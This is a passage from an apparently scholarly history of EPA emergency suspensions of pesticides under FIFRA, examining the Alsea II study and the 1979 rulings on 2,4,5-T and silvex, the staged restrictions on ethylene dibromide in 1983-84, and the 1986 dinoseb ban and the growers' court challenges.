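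Human exposure was much harder to determine. To match the dose in Dow's study, a woman weighing 60 kilograms would have to take in 0.06 micrograms of TCDD a day. If 2,4,5-T contained 0.1 parts per million of TCDD, she would have to take in 0.6 grams of the herbicide, far more than anyone would get from occasional drift. But TCDD might last longer in the environment than 2,4,5-T and build up in body fat, and a human fetus might be more sensitive than a rat's. At that concentration, all the 2,4,5-T that EPA stopped contained only about 300 grams of TCDD a year, but that is about five billion of those daily doses. EPA could not determine from the animal studies how much of it reached pregnant women.

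EPA had no measurements of the women's exposure either. It admitted in its order that Alsea II contained no such data, but concluded that it was "reasonable and in the public interest to assume" the women had been exposed. EPA reasoned that TCDD should cause miscarriages and that miscarriages had risen where and when people sprayed 2,4,5-T, so exposure was the likely explanation. This inference is sensible if the rise was real and nothing else could explain it, so it depended on the quality of Alsea II.

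### How Alsea II worked

The researchers compared three parts of Oregon. The study area was a stretch of forested coastal mountains around Alsea, the control area was on the state's eastern border, and an urban area next to the study area, where nobody sprayed 2,4,5-T, served as a further comparison. From the in-patient records of seven hospitals, they counted miscarriages before the twentieth week of pregnancy from 1972 to 1977. For each area and month they then calculated an index:

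index = miscarriages treated in hospital among women living in the area ÷ live births in the area

They also plotted how much 2,4,5-T people had sprayed each month, though only for the Alsea Basin, a part of the study area.

Over the full six years, the index was significantly higher in the study area than in either of the other areas, so chance alone was unlikely to explain the difference. It also varied through the year, with a pronounced peak in the study area in June, and was correlated with the amount of spraying two or three months earlier.

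The June peak is the most striking result, because it came when an effect of the spring spraying would be expected. Yet the index followed a cycle of about four months in all three areas, including the unsprayed one, so something other than spraying was also making miscarriages rise and fall with the seasons. About three-quarters of the spraying took place in the last three years, so the researchers also analysed the two halves of the period separately, and said this strengthened their conclusions. They also warned that "correlation does not necessarily mean causation".

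### What Dow's side said in court

Dow and 20 other manufacturers and users sued on 6 March. Judge Harvey refused an immediate stay the next day and heard four days of evidence in April. EPA wanted him to cancel the hearing and consider only its own record. He refused, so the study's critics were able to testify.

Their most serious objection was to the index itself, because many women who miscarry go to a doctor's office or clinic without entering a hospital. If doctors near Alsea sent more of their patients to hospital than doctors in eastern Oregon did, the study area would have a higher index even if women in both areas miscarried equally often. EPA admitted that it assumed equal rates of hospital treatment. Judge Harvey accepted the assumption because hospital records were quick, cheap and reliable, and because the critics had no figures showing that the rates differed.

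The critics also objected to the data. The researchers had counted emergency-room cases at one hospital but not at the others, some hospitals had held back information, and many women from the control area had gone to hospitals across the border in Idaho that the study left out. Missing those women's miscarriages would make the control area look healthier than it was, unless the study had also missed their births. EPA offered evidence that none of this mattered much. The judge thought the objections "without question" weakened the study's credibility, but again found no hard data to support them.

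Two statisticians for the manufacturers, Mantel and Downs, disputed that there was a significant relationship. They said it disappeared on a simple test of the same figures, and that any relationship came from an unusual number of miscarriages in June 1976, which could have been chance. Temporary summer residents might also have raised the index, since a woman who miscarried near Alsea but gave birth elsewhere would add to the numerator but not the denominator. Judge Harvey said these criticisms called the study into serious question, but he upheld EPA's reliance on it because other testimony supported a possible link.

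The judge was less impressed by two other arguments in Dow's favor. In 1976 an industrial accident had exposed people in Seveso, Italy, to large amounts of TCDD, and early figures showed no large increase in miscarriages. An EPA expert conceded that there should have been a large increase if Alsea II were right. But the judge had only incomplete, second-hand accounts of the Seveso studies, which had had trouble collecting data. Dow's expert Dr. Gehring testified that women near Alsea could not possibly have taken in enough TCDD to harm a pregnancy. His calculation assumed a safe dose for humans, which nobody had established, and the judge noted that women might have been exposed through water, food or skin contact.

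The judge repeatedly faulted the critics for offering speculation without hard data. But EPA's researchers had about four months to do the study, while the hearing began 36 days after the orders. Dow's lawyers won access to EPA's documents only on 19 March, 17 days before it began. Collecting hospital records from two parts of Oregon in that time would have been nearly impossible. The law puts the burden of proof on the registrant, who in an emergency may have no time to meet it.

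### What happened to the study afterwards

*A Scientific Critique of the EPA Alsea II Study and Report* (Wagner, Witt and colleagues, 1979), a long review by six authors led by Sheldon Wagner at Oregon State University, concluded that any relationship between herbicides and miscarriages around Alsea was "not apparent" and that the Alsea II data could not be used to test for one. This does not show that the spraying was safe, because data that cannot be used to test for a relationship cannot rule one out.

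Congress asked whether anyone independent had checked the study before EPA acted on it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that apparently few had. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency's Procedures for Suspending a Pesticide* (1980) reported that EPA had no written policy on reviewing studies of this kind. The agency generally asked two to four outside experts to read the results, but officials said there had been no time for that. The Administrator had also waived the comments of the agency's Scientific Advisory Panel, as the law allows when human health is in imminent danger. GAO wanted Congress to consider requiring the panel's advice before a final suspension order. EPA could still impose an emergency ban first, and scientists would check the evidence while it was in force.

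Edwin Johnson, an EPA pesticide official, publicly defended the agency, saying that it could not take things off the market without good cause and was "not acting like a bunch of lunatics". EPA also went back to Oregon to look for TCDD in tissue from affected infants and from animals, which might have supplied the missing evidence of exposure. According to Wendy Wagner, EPA had still not released the results when she wrote, and a lawyer was suing to get them.

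When EPA proposed in December 1979 to cancel the remaining uses of 2,4,5-T, its supporting documents relied on animal tests and exposure estimates and did not mention Alsea II. This may be because they dealt with rice, rangeland and land without crops, while Alsea II was about forests. But EPA had called the study "a dramatic and troubling new point of departure" nine months earlier, and it would be odd to leave out good evidence that TCDD from spraying caused miscarriages. The Scientific Advisory Panel, reviewing the same proposal, broadly agreed with EPA's reading of the animal studies but found no "immediate or substantial hazard" in the remaining uses.

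The animal evidence had also improved less than EPA hoped. In the cancellation case, Dow demanded the records of unfinished TCDD studies at doses as low as five parts per trillion. The researchers refused to hand them over because their work on a no-effect level was incomplete, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1980). So the safe dose that Dr. Gehring had assumed in 1979, and that EPA said nobody had found, was still unsettled a year later.

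The State of Oregon now lists Alsea II under "Historical Documents" on its *Reports and Resources* page, which also has material from its 2011 testing for other herbicides. The Oregon State verdict on the study still seems the fairest. Alsea II compared areas rather than individual women, measured hospital treatment rather than miscarriages, and had no data on exposure. It justified doing a better study, and EPA used it to stop the spraying before one existed.

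### Judge Harvey's definition of an emergency

Judge Harvey ruled on 12 April, six weeks after the orders and in the middle of the spraying season. No earlier case had defined "emergency". EPA defined it as a threat so immediate that continued use would probably cause unreasonable harm during a suspension hearing. He thought this substantially right, and explained it by comparing suspensions under FIFRA with court injunctions.

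A court can issue a temporary restraining order, often within hours, to prevent irreparable harm until it can hold a hearing. After that hearing it can issue a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial, and after the trial a permanent one. FIFRA's emergency suspension, ordinary suspension and cancellation correspond to these three steps. In both systems, the official who acts first has to consider what will happen before the next hearing.

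The comparison with a temporary restraining order is helpful, but an emergency suspension gives companies less protection in two ways. First, it can last much longer. At that time, a federal restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally expired after ten days unless the judge extended it, while the 1979 suspension was expected to last three and a half to four months. Second, a restraining order is granted by a judge who is not one of the parties, whereas under FIFRA, EPA itself decides that there is an emergency and orders the suspension. A company's first chance to put its case to someone independent is in court, after the suspension has begun.

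Judge Harvey then refined EPA's definition by adapting the appeals court's test for an imminent hazard. An emergency exists if serious harm is substantially likely in the three or four months that a suspension case would realistically take, instead of the year or two for cancellation. To apply it, he said, one should look at five factors:

1. how serious the threatened harm is;
2. how immediate it is;
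3. how probable it is;
4. how much the public would benefit from continued use during the suspension process;
5. the nature and extent of the information that the Administrator had when making the decision.

The fifth factor comes from his view, based on the legislative history, that a hearing is a way of gathering information. He pointed out that the Administrator can overrule the presiding judge anyway, as Train did over chlordane. If the Administrator already knows enough, or if waiting to learn more would do too much harm, the case for holding the hearing first is weak. A company would object that a hearing also protects it from an agency that has made up its mind, and the Administrator's power to overrule the judge weakens that protection.

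For 2,4,5-T, nobody really disputed that miscarriages were a serious harm or that the spraying season had arrived. EPA considered the benefits of four months' use small, because other herbicides were available and its economists thought that ranchers could postpone treating their pastures. The economists estimated that switching herbicides would cost forestry between $10 million and $39 million over two years. According to The Press' *Hearings begin on 2,4,5-T ban* (1979), Dow maintained that no alternative achieved the same public benefits, but most of the evidence that its side brought to court was about longer periods. A four-month ban starting in March does take away most of a year's spraying, though, so foresters lost more than the short period suggests. The remaining questions were how probable the harm was and how good EPA's information was, and both depended heavily on Alsea II.

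### Upheld "with great reluctance"

Judge Harvey could review the orders only for arbitrariness or a breach of procedure, so he did not ask whether the evidence met his own definition. He read the cases as requiring EPA to consider the relevant factors and avoid a clear error of judgment, while allowing it to rely on "inconclusive but suggestive" results. To win, Dow apparently had to show that EPA's conclusions had no foundation at all. He also thought that Congress had wanted dangerous pesticides off the market without delay, and he applied the factors with that aim in mind.

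So he upheld both orders, but "with great reluctance", and said he would not have ordered the emergency suspensions himself on the information EPA had.

The result follows because EPA must find a substantial likelihood of serious harm, but a court checks only whether the agency had some rational basis for that finding. There are good arguments for such lenient review. Judges are not epidemiologists, and regulators often have to prevent harm before they can be certain of it, as explained in an earlier decision on lead in gasoline that Judge Harvey quoted at length. If EPA had to win a full scientific argument before every emergency order, it could rarely issue one.

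The argument for deference is weaker here than usual, though. Courts defer to agencies partly because of the expertise and procedures behind their decisions. In February 1979 there had been no hearing, no advice from the Scientific Advisory Panel and, according to GAO, little sign of outside review. Dow argued that EPA had failed to answer criticism of Alsea II by EPA's own employees and contractors, but Dow offered no testimony on the point and the judge rejected the argument. The companies soon withdrew from the suspension hearing, so it never produced a ruling on the study either.

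A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, but lawyers have kept using this one. The Department of Justice cited it in telling the Supreme Court how EPA judges an emergency. *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's note to clients on the Dacthal order, still lists the five factors.

### Silvex

Silvex is a harder test of the reasoning, because Alsea II was about 2,4,5-T and nobody had done a similar study of silvex. EPA wrote a separate 85-page order for it, *Decision and emergency order suspending registrations for certain uses* (1979). In court, the agency defended the suspension by arguing that the two chemicals were similar, that both contained TCDD, and that animal studies showed the harm TCDD could cause. It also expected people who lost 2,4,5-T to use silvex instead.

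Judge Harvey received very little evidence about silvex from either side. He found "minimal evidence" in the record to support the ban but upheld it because the manufacturers had offered only speculative affidavits that people were not exposed. The silvex ban survived mostly because silvex's defenders had concentrated on 2,4,5-T, whose ban he upheld only narrowly.

The argument from similarity is reasonable, because if TCDD caused the harm, it should not matter which herbicide contained it. But the argument can be no stronger than the evidence on 2,4,5-T, and it also assumes that silvex exposed people to similar amounts of TCDD.

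The substitution argument is stronger for some uses than for others. Stopping both herbicides at once made sense for forests, pasture and rights-of-way, where a ban on 2,4,5-T alone might have led the same crews to spray silvex that spring. EPA had accepted some substitution of this kind in 1974, when it suspended aldrin and expected some farmers to turn to heptachlor, but silvex contained the same contaminant as 2,4,5-T.

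The concern that users would switch from 2,4,5-T to silvex does not explain the ban on silvex in home and garden products or for weed control in water. The government had stopped most of the equivalent uses of 2,4,5-T in 1970, so the 1979 order could hardly push more homeowners towards silvex. For these uses EPA needed a direct reason to think that silvex was dangerous. Its reason was much the same as USDA's in 1970, that pregnant women might come into contact with TCDD more easily on a lawn than in a forest. EPA's economists also expected homeowners to spend about the same on other products, so a ban would cost them little. These are good reasons for a suspension but weaker reasons for an emergency one, because silvex had been on sale for lawns throughout the nine years since USDA acted, and the study that made February 1979 urgent did not cover lawn use.

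## Deciding how much to stop: ethylene dibromide, 1983

In 1979 EPA stopped foresters from spraying 2,4,5-T but let rice growers continue. Four years later it made finer distinctions among the uses of ethylene dibromide (EDB). On 30 September 1983 it immediately stopped sales of EDB for treating soil. It began to cancel the use of EDB on stored grain, milling machinery and felled logs, gave fruit shippers eleven months to stop, and let a few small uses continue. In February 1984, after Florida had found EDB in food and taken products off the shelves, EPA issued a second emergency order to stop its use on grain and milling machinery.

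### What people used it for

Until 1981 American farmers injected about 18 million pounds of EDB into their fields each year, according to *Ethylene Dibromide: History, Health Effects, and Policy Questions* (Simpson 1984), a Congressional Research Service paper. That was about 90 percent of all the EDB used as a pesticide. Farmers used it to kill nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil, before planting pineapples, cotton, peanuts and more than 30 other crops, mostly in the South, California and Hawaii. They relied on it more after the government banned DBCP, another chemical used against nematodes.

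Mills and grain stores used far less. Grain handlers poured about 57,500 pounds onto stored grain in 1982, and millers injected about 465,000 pounds into their machinery in 1977. *EDB and the Agriculture Community* (Zinn, 1984) explains that EDB suited grain because it got through the shell and destroyed pest eggs. Fruit shippers used about 83,500 pounds in 1977 to kill fruit flies in citrus, papayas and other produce. Quarantine rules required some treatment of this kind to keep out pests that are expensive to eradicate. Eradicating the Mediterranean fruit fly after it became established in California cost about $100 million.

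Only about 3 percent of the EDB that Americans used as a pesticide went to grain and milling. But some of the EDB on wheat ended up in bread, while officials believed for years that the EDB used in fields reached almost nobody.

### What EPA knew before 1983

In 1956 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempted EDB on grain from the usual limits on pesticide residues because it believed that the chemical evaporated before anyone ate the food. Chemists at the time could not detect small amounts. By 1973 several studies had reported cancers and mutations in laboratory animals. In 1975 the Environmental Defense Fund asked EPA to suspend or cancel EDB. EPA opened a formal review in December 1977, and its notice already reported EDB in food.

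The animal evidence was strong. Researchers had found tumours in both sexes of more than one species, in various organs and at several doses. Rats developed tumours after breathing air with 10 parts per million of EDB, half the level that federal rules allowed in workplaces. In an internal study, EPA calculated that, in theory, 999 of every 1,000 workers exposed at the legal limit could get cancer. The few studies of exposed people were too weak statistically to confirm or rule out a risk. EPA has since classified EDB as a probable human carcinogen, according to its EDB fact sheet.

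In December 1980 EPA proposed to cancel the use of EDB on grain, milling machinery and logs and to phase out its use on fruit over two years. It proposed to keep the soil use, because it saw no sign that people were exposed to much EDB that way. In 1983 EPA almost reversed these priorities when it stopped the soil use immediately and acted more slowly on the grain uses.

Tests of groundwater had changed its view. They found EDB in Georgia in March 1982, and later in Florida, California and Hawaii. EPA estimated the extra cancer risk from a lifetime of drinking contaminated water:

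| EDB in drinking water | Extra lifetime cancer risk |
|---|---|
| 0.02 parts per billion | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 parts per billion | 15 in 100,000 |
| 1 part per billion | 150 in 100,000 |

The estimated risk rises in proportion to the concentration of EDB in the water. Federal agencies had regulated several other chemicals at a lifetime risk of around one in a million to one in 100,000. To keep the risk at one in 100,000, water could contain no more than about 0.007 parts per billion of EDB. There was no federal limit for EDB in drinking water, and on the usual schedule one was unlikely before the end of 1986.

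EPA's emergency order came eighteen months after the discovery in Georgia. Florida banned the soil use in July 1983, two months before EPA did. As with 2,4,5-T, the emergency arose partly because the agency had taken so long to act on what it knew.

### The September decision

| Use | EPA's decision, September 1983 | What happened by spring 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Soil | Sales stopped at once | No company appealed |
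| Stored grain and milling machinery | Cancellation, with use allowed during any hearing | Second emergency order in February |
| Felled logs | Cancellation | Colorado appealed |
| Citrus and other fruit | Phase-out by 1 September 1984 | Temporary residue limit in March; US use had nearly ended |
| Beehives, stored clothing and furniture, Japanese beetles | Use allowed, with new labels | EPA required more data |

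EPA justified the soil order by pointing to "significant new evidence" of contaminated groundwater in several states. Yet the order stopped only sale and distribution. Growers could still use stocks they already had, Zinn reports, which is hard to square with a finding that continued use was an emergency. (EPA later paid $2.8 million for 328,000 gallons of leftover EDB, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA to Burn Stocks of Banned Pesticide*.)

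The companies did not ask for a hearing on either emergency order. Simpson's paper suggests one reason is that EDB's manufacturers made most of their money from leaded gasoline and only a little from agriculture. If they would not have asked for a hearing without the emergency either, EPA gained only about five days by declaring an emergency. But they might have asked for an ordinary hearing, because they could have kept selling during it.

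EPA's reasoning on grain was weaker. Its press release described residues in treated grain as the main risk to the public from the uses it was cancelling, and the document behind the decision called grain fumigation the major known dietary risk from EDB. According to Aidala, EPA had found EDB in 20 of 22 flour samples, at up to 4,200 parts per billion. Biscuits baked from the contaminated flour contained 36 parts per billion on average and up to 260. EPA promised to keep testing and to consider an emergency suspension if it could establish the extent of the hazard more clearly.

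There is a reasonable case for treating the two uses differently. Twenty-two samples are few for a food the whole country eats. Residues in grain also fall once fumigation stops, while contaminated groundwater may be very hard to clean. But EPA's announcement mentioned only the small number of samples, and cancellation let grain handlers keep using EDB for the one or two years a hearing would take.

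EPA had a middle option, which was to give notice of an ordinary suspension for grain on 30 September. The process would have ended in late November if it had moved as fast as the aldrin case, or on 25 February if it had moved as slowly as the chlordane case. The emergency order that EPA eventually issued took effect in early March, so an ordinary suspension would probably have stopped the grain use at least as soon, and the companies would have had their hearing first. EPA would still have had to find an imminent hazard in September, and it may have doubted that its flour samples were enough evidence.

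For fruit, EPA gave shippers time to develop alternatives. Grapefruit bound for Japan could go into cold storage for 28 days, but trips within the United States were too short for that, and FDA did not yet allow irradiation. EPA estimated that a lifetime of eating treated citrus raised the average consumer's cancer risk by one in 100,000. If that risk builds up evenly over 70 years, the eleven-month phase-out added a risk of only about one in 7.6 million.

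The estimate may be low. EPA had found averages of about 50 parts per billion in the edible part of oranges and grapefruit from Sunbelt supermarkets, but California officials reported an average of 200 in Florida citrus over five years. Even at 200, the added risk for an average consumer would be about one in two million. The phase-out preserved up to $29 million a year in trade, mostly grapefruit exports to Japan, so a large part of the risk fell on Japanese consumers and American packing-house workers.

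A firm end date also seems to have worked on its own. By 2 March 1984, six months before the deadline, EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus could say that American use of EDB on citrus had "essentially ceased". Florida was replacing it with methyl bromide. California had closed its borders to treated fruit in January, which must have sped up the change.

Unions repeatedly asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, for an emergency limit on EDB in the air. OSHA refused because it saw no documented evidence of an emergency, although the government's own occupational health institute had recommended one. In October 1983 OSHA proposed cutting the existing limit from 20 parts per million to 0.1 through ordinary rulemaking. Measurements in workplaces had reached 23.4 parts per million, and workers might have been breathing more EDB than had given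 rats tumours. That same autumn EPA, which was applying a different law, found an emergency in contaminated groundwater. EPA did order protective clothing, respirators and changes to fumigation buildings in the meantime.

### Florida tests the food

Florida began testing food for EDB in September 1983. On 20 December it ordered shops to stop selling grain products with more than one part per billion, the lowest level its laboratories could detect. Shops took muffin mixes, cake mixes and grits off their shelves over the holidays.

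EPA had never set a limit for EDB in these foods, because the 1956 exemption was still in force. A state that found EDB in a cake mix therefore had little federal guidance on how much was safe. On 5 January EPA announced that it was considering an emergency suspension for grain and milling machinery. Five days later its officials held an emergency meeting with the Department of Agriculture and the food industry. Ruckelshaus announced the order on 3 February. According to The Christian Science Monitor, he said that new data received four days earlier showed higher levels than EPA had expected.

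EPA's stated reason was that its understanding of the food supply had changed. According to William Havender's 1984 Wall Street Journal article *What Wasn't Said About EDB*, EPA based its first estimate on a single study of flour from the government's school-lunch program. Health agencies, food companies and others had since analysed thousands of retail samples. EPA now concluded that the extra risk from continued use during the hearings was "unacceptable".

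This is hard to reconcile with what EPA told the Senate Agriculture Committee five days later. An EPA staff member said that grain products in a typical diet probably contained about three parts per billion, and that this would fall to zero in three to five years. EPA considered the risk in that period extremely small. If so, it is unclear why another year or two of fumigation would be unacceptable.

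A rough calculation from EPA's drinking-water estimates makes both statements easier to understand. Someone who drinks two litres of water and eats 200 grams of grain products a day would get 15 times as much EDB from food at three parts per billion as from water at 0.02 parts per billion. The lifetime risk from that food would be about 45 in 100,000, and the risk from eating it for two years would be about 1.3 in 100,000. The two-year risk is small for any one person, but it is roughly what agencies tolerated over a whole lifetime for other chemicals, and nearly everyone in the country ate grain.

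The benefits of waiting had also shrunk. Most millers had voluntarily stopped using EDB by the end of September 1983 because of the bad publicity, and they could buy several other grain fumigants, often at a lower price. Under FIFRA's risk-benefit test, these facts are a better argument for the February order than the new data, but the same argument was already available when EPA made its September decision.

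Havender's *EDB and the Marigold Option* called the episode a "hysteria" and argued that ambitious state officials, environmentalists and journalists had forced Ruckelshaus to act. The dates partly support this, since EPA did not act on grain until Florida had taken products off store shelves. But EPA documents had discussed EDB in flour and baked goods since 1980, based on studies done in 1978, so Florida's tests made the public aware of a problem that EPA had known about for years.

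### Limits for food already in the shops

Stopping fumigation did not remove EDB from grain already fumigated. The country had 7.7 billion bushels in storage, and estimates of the share containing EDB ranged from 2 percent to more than 50 percent. So on 3 February EPA also recommended limits of 900 parts per billion in raw grain, 150 in flour and mixes, and 30 in ready-to-eat food. The limits fell at each stage because milling and baking drive off EDB.

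EPA relied on FDA "action levels", which were informal enforcement thresholds, because formal legal limits would have caused problems. Federal food law prohibited additives that cause cancer in animals, but it allowed residues in processed food up to the limit for the raw crop. If EPA had set a formal limit of 900 for wheat, FDA might have been unable to act against a cake mix at 500. A limit low enough to protect people eating the finished food would have made much of the stored grain illegal to sell.

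Only about 2 percent of stored grain exceeded the recommended limits, along with 1 percent of wheat mixes, 7 percent of corn mixes, and 1 or 2 percent of ready-to-eat products. Millers could not legally blend contaminated grain with clean grain to get below the limit, but they could heat it, air it or let it sit.

The limits were voluntary until 23 April, and states could always set stricter ones. Massachusetts allowed one part per billion in any food. New York allowed 10 in ready-to-eat food and, like several other states, none in baby food. A survey in early February counted 29 states that had accepted EPA's figures and 10 that had banned certain products. Companies could legally send food that one state rejected to another with looser rules, so the strictest states protected their residents partly at the expense of people elsewhere. The one-part limit also had a practical weakness, because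 at around that level, Simpson notes, laboratories testing the same sample could get results that differed by a factor of ten.

Environmental groups argued that no level was safe, and some threatened to sue unless EPA allowed no EDB in finished food. Some health professionals thought the limits too loose for infants and children. The Grocery Manufacturers of America replied that residues averaged two parts per billion or less and would keep falling, so limits were unnecessary. Aidala compares EDB with aflatoxin, a natural mould poison that is a more potent carcinogen in animals. The government allowed 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin in food, so EPA's limit of 30 for EDB looks fairly ordinary.

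EPA was slower to protect people who ate fruit. In September 1983 it said it would set temporary limits where appropriate during the phase-out, but it did not set one for citrus until 2 March 1984. That limit was 250 parts per billion in the whole fruit, equivalent to about 30 in the part people eat. For the five months before that, citrus had no limit on residues, even though EPA had deliberately allowed the use to continue.

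### What the division saved and what it left

When EPA suspended dinoseb three years later, it stopped every use in the country at once. If it had done that with EDB in September 1983, growers would have lost the fruit trade for a season, and beekeepers and the Japanese beetle program would have lost a minor tool. Suspending only some uses avoided those losses, but they were modest next to the $40 million a year that EPA estimated soil fumigation was worth, which growers lost anyway. Most of the EDB exposure that the partial suspension left in place came from grain, where delay was least justified by EPA's own figures.

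The decision did not affect the use of EDB in gasoline, which accounted for most of the country's EDB and which FIFRA did not cover. EPA maintained that people breathed in little EDB from fuel compared with their exposure from agriculture. New York State disagreed and estimated a much greater overall risk, partly because it counted EDB in the air. Separately, EPA was interested in phasing out leaded fuel faster.

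The other gap was that the substitutes could also be harmful. The approved alternatives for grain included carbon tetrachloride, ethylene dichloride and methyl bromide, whose harmful effects Simpson describes as very similar to those of EDB. EPA had been reviewing carbon tetrachloride since 1980, and methyl bromide had reportedly just tested positive in an animal cancer study. The main chemical alternative for soil was under investigation as a possible groundwater contaminant. Growers had already moved from DBCP to EDB, and some were now likely to move to another chemical with the same problem.

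EPA had examined one chemical and decided which of its uses to stop, whereas Canada examined grain fumigation and decided which chemicals to stop. On 23 January 1984, eleven days before EPA's second order, the Canadian government suspended five grain fumigants together, including EDB, carbon tetrachloride and ethylene dichloride. Canadian grain handlers could not replace EDB with either of the other two, but American handlers still could.

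## Weighing the benefits in the time available: dinoseb, 1986

Even in an emergency, FIFRA allows EPA to ban a pesticide only if its risks outweigh its benefits. For dinoseb, a weedkiller that American farmers had used for about forty years, EPA had alarming new evidence about the risks but little information about the benefits. It suspended every use on 7 October 1986. Vegetable and berry growers in the Pacific Northwest sued, arguing that EPA had not considered what the ban would cost them, and two federal courts agreed. The courts also had to decide whether growers could sue after the manufacturers had given up.

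### The new evidence

Farmers used dinoseb mainly to kill broadleaf weeds in crops such as soybeans, cotton, peanuts and potatoes. Potato growers also used it to dry the leaves before harvest. In 1986 a West German manufacturer ran new toxicology tests and gave EPA the results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dinoseb Banned as Herbicide; Danger to Workers Cited*. EPA and California's agriculture department soon warned pregnant women not to use dinoseb while officials studied the results.

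EPA concluded that dinoseb could cause irreversible birth defects in the children of women exposed to it during pregnancy. It could also reduce men's fertility or make them sterile, and it could cause acute poisoning. The people at risk were workers who handled dinoseb or were near it when it was sprayed. Federal and state regulators saw no hazard to people who ate the treated crops.

This evidence was stronger than EPA's evidence on 2,4,5-T in one important way. In 1979 EPA had little idea how much of that herbicide reached pregnant women, whereas workers were clearly taking in harmful amounts of dinoseb. California recorded 88 poisonings among workers applying it between 1981 and 1985, and EPA officials blamed it for the death of a Texas farmworker in 1983. These cases show that ordinary farm work could expose someone to enough dinoseb to make them ill, though not that it caused birth defects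 in people.

The type of harm also made a short delay more dangerous. A baby's brain and spine begin to form in the first weeks of pregnancy, often before the mother knows she is pregnant. A warning to pregnant women would therefore come too late for some, and a few days of spraying at the wrong time might cause permanent damage.

### One order for every use

EPA's emergency order covered about 300 products. To find an imminent hazard, EPA weighed dinoseb's risks and benefits over the time a cancellation case would take, and to find an emergency, it weighed them over the time a suspension hearing would take. The Justice Department acknowledged that EPA had limited information on what dinoseb was worth to farmers.

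A suspension hearing that began in October 1986 would have ended in early December if it moved as fast as the aldrin case, or in early March if it moved as slowly as the chlordane case. Growers generally plant peas and beans in spring, so a ban during the hearing would have cost most Northwest growers little. But a ban lasting through a cancellation case of a year or two would have covered at least one full growing season. The growers' losses therefore counted mostly against EPA's finding of an imminent hazard.

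The season also weakens EPA's case for acting before a hearing, at least in the Northwest, where little spraying would have taken place during the hearing. This objection is weaker for the country as a whole, because some farmers were probably still spraying that autumn, on potatoes for example, and a nationwide order had to protect their workers too.

At least 80 companies held dinoseb registrations, but only four asked for a suspension hearing. The hearing opened on 20 October and all four withdrew ten days later, according to Judge Redden (1987) in *Love v. Thomas*, the case the Northwest growers brought in Oregon. The suspension then became final. The companies may have thought a hearing was not worth the expense, since they could not sell dinoseb in the meantime and the law offered compensation for unsold stock.

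EPA had published the order on 14 October, so growers had 16 days to hear of it and persuade a company to keep contesting it. Even during the hearing, they could only have filed briefs. Gladiolus growers in Michigan, who used dinoseb against ragweed, apparently did not know about the hearing until November. They also sued, and Judge Enslen heard their case in *Nagel v. Thomas* (1987).

### Asking EPA to reconsider

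Growers could still ask EPA to change the order. The regulations for reopening a final suspension, known as Subpart D, allow EPA to modify the order for a particular group of users. To get a hearing, the growers first had to present substantial new evidence that they could not have found earlier. If EPA decided that they had not, its refusal to hold a hearing was final.

The American Dry Pea and Lentil Association applied on 20 January 1987, on behalf of growers in the Palouse, a farming region in eastern Washington and Idaho. EPA agreed to a hearing in mid-February, and the hearing ended on 10 March. The presiding judge recommended allowing dinoseb on dry peas, lentils and chickpeas under strict conditions, one of which barred women under 45 from applying the pesticide. EPA approved the recommendation on 30 March, 69 days after the association applied.

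The Northwest Food Processors Association, which represented 70 growers and processors in Oregon, Washington and Idaho, applied on 11 February for permission to use dinoseb on green peas, snap beans, caneberries (such as raspberries and blackberries) and cucurbits (cucumbers, squash and zucchini). It said that no other pesticide was effective on these crops and that its members would suffer large losses. On 1 April, two days after allowing dinoseb on dry peas, EPA refused a hearing on green peas and snap beans. It had still not decided about caneberries and cucurbits when the growers' court case ended.

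| Crop | Asked EPA to reconsider | EPA's answer | Result in the trial court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry peas, lentils, chickpeas | 20 January 1987 | Hearing held; limited use from 30 March | Not part of a lawsuit |
| Green peas, snap beans | 11 February 1987 | Hearing refused on 1 April | Use allowed with conditions, 15 April |
| Caneberries, cucurbits | 11 February 1987 | None by 15 April | Use allowed with conditions, 15 April |
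| Michigan gladioli | Never asked | None | Lawsuit dismissed, 27 May |

Dry peas and green peas are the same species, so it looks odd that the two decisions differed. The Justice Department explained that the Palouse growers had submitted materially different evidence. That may well be true, since the two groups used different data and sold into different markets. A hearing on green peas would have been the obvious way to find out how much the difference mattered.

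The test also suits this situation badly. It works well when users have already had a chance to give evidence and should not get another merely because they lost. But EPA gave no warning of the dinoseb order, so growers had no reason to collect evidence about their crops beforehand. Much of what they knew came from forty years of farming with dinoseb, and an official who read the rule strictly could say they might have discovered all of it before October 1986. EPA was more flexible with the Palouse growers, but the rule did not require it to be.

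### Twelve days in Oregon

James Love, an Oregon farmer and packer, sued on 3 April 1987 with the food processors and a berry company. They asked the court to allow dinoseb on their four groups of crops in Oregon, Washington and Idaho. EPA had until 9 April to respond, the trial took place on 13 and 14 April, and Redden issued an injunction on 15 April. He published his full reasons on 21 May.

EPA argued that the court had no power to hear the case and that, if it did, it should consider only the evidence EPA had in October. Redden rejected both arguments and admitted a large amount of other material, much of it produced in the months after the order. He held that the order was arbitrary because EPA had issued it knowing very little about dinoseb's benefits in the Northwest. He then suspended the ban for the growers' crops, with restrictive conditions on use. His order also overtook EPA's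 unfinished decision on caneberries and cucurbits.

Twelve days is fast for a federal court, and the growers needed a fast decision because of the planting season. But the speed affected who took part. The trial was between growers and EPA, and the farmworkers whom the ban protected joined the case only when EPA appealed.

### Could the growers sue at all?

The answer depended on how three paragraphs of section 6(c) fit together. Paragraph 2 bars court review if no registrant asks for a hearing, and Congress wrote in paragraph 3, on emergencies, that "paragraph (2) shall apply". But paragraph 4 allows an immediate challenge to an order issued "prior to a hearing" if a registrant agrees. None of these paragraphs expressly covers a company that asks for a hearing and then changes its mind.

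Redden reasoned that the companies had asked for a hearing, so paragraph 2 did not protect the order from review. No hearing had taken place, so the order still counted as one issued before a hearing. Enslen thought Redden had wanted to give the growers a chance to be heard in court.

In January 1988 the appeals court in San Francisco decided, by a majority, that the growers could sue, but for a different reason. The majority thought that withdrawing a request was the same as never making one. It then distinguished emergency suspensions from ordinary ones, in which EPA proposes an order and issues the actual order after the hearing or after the companies give up the hearing. The majority read the bar on review in paragraph 2 as referring to that later order. An emergency order is already in force, and without a hearing no new order replaces it. So the majority concluded that paragraph 4 applied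 and that courts could review the emergency order until EPA made its final decision on cancellation.

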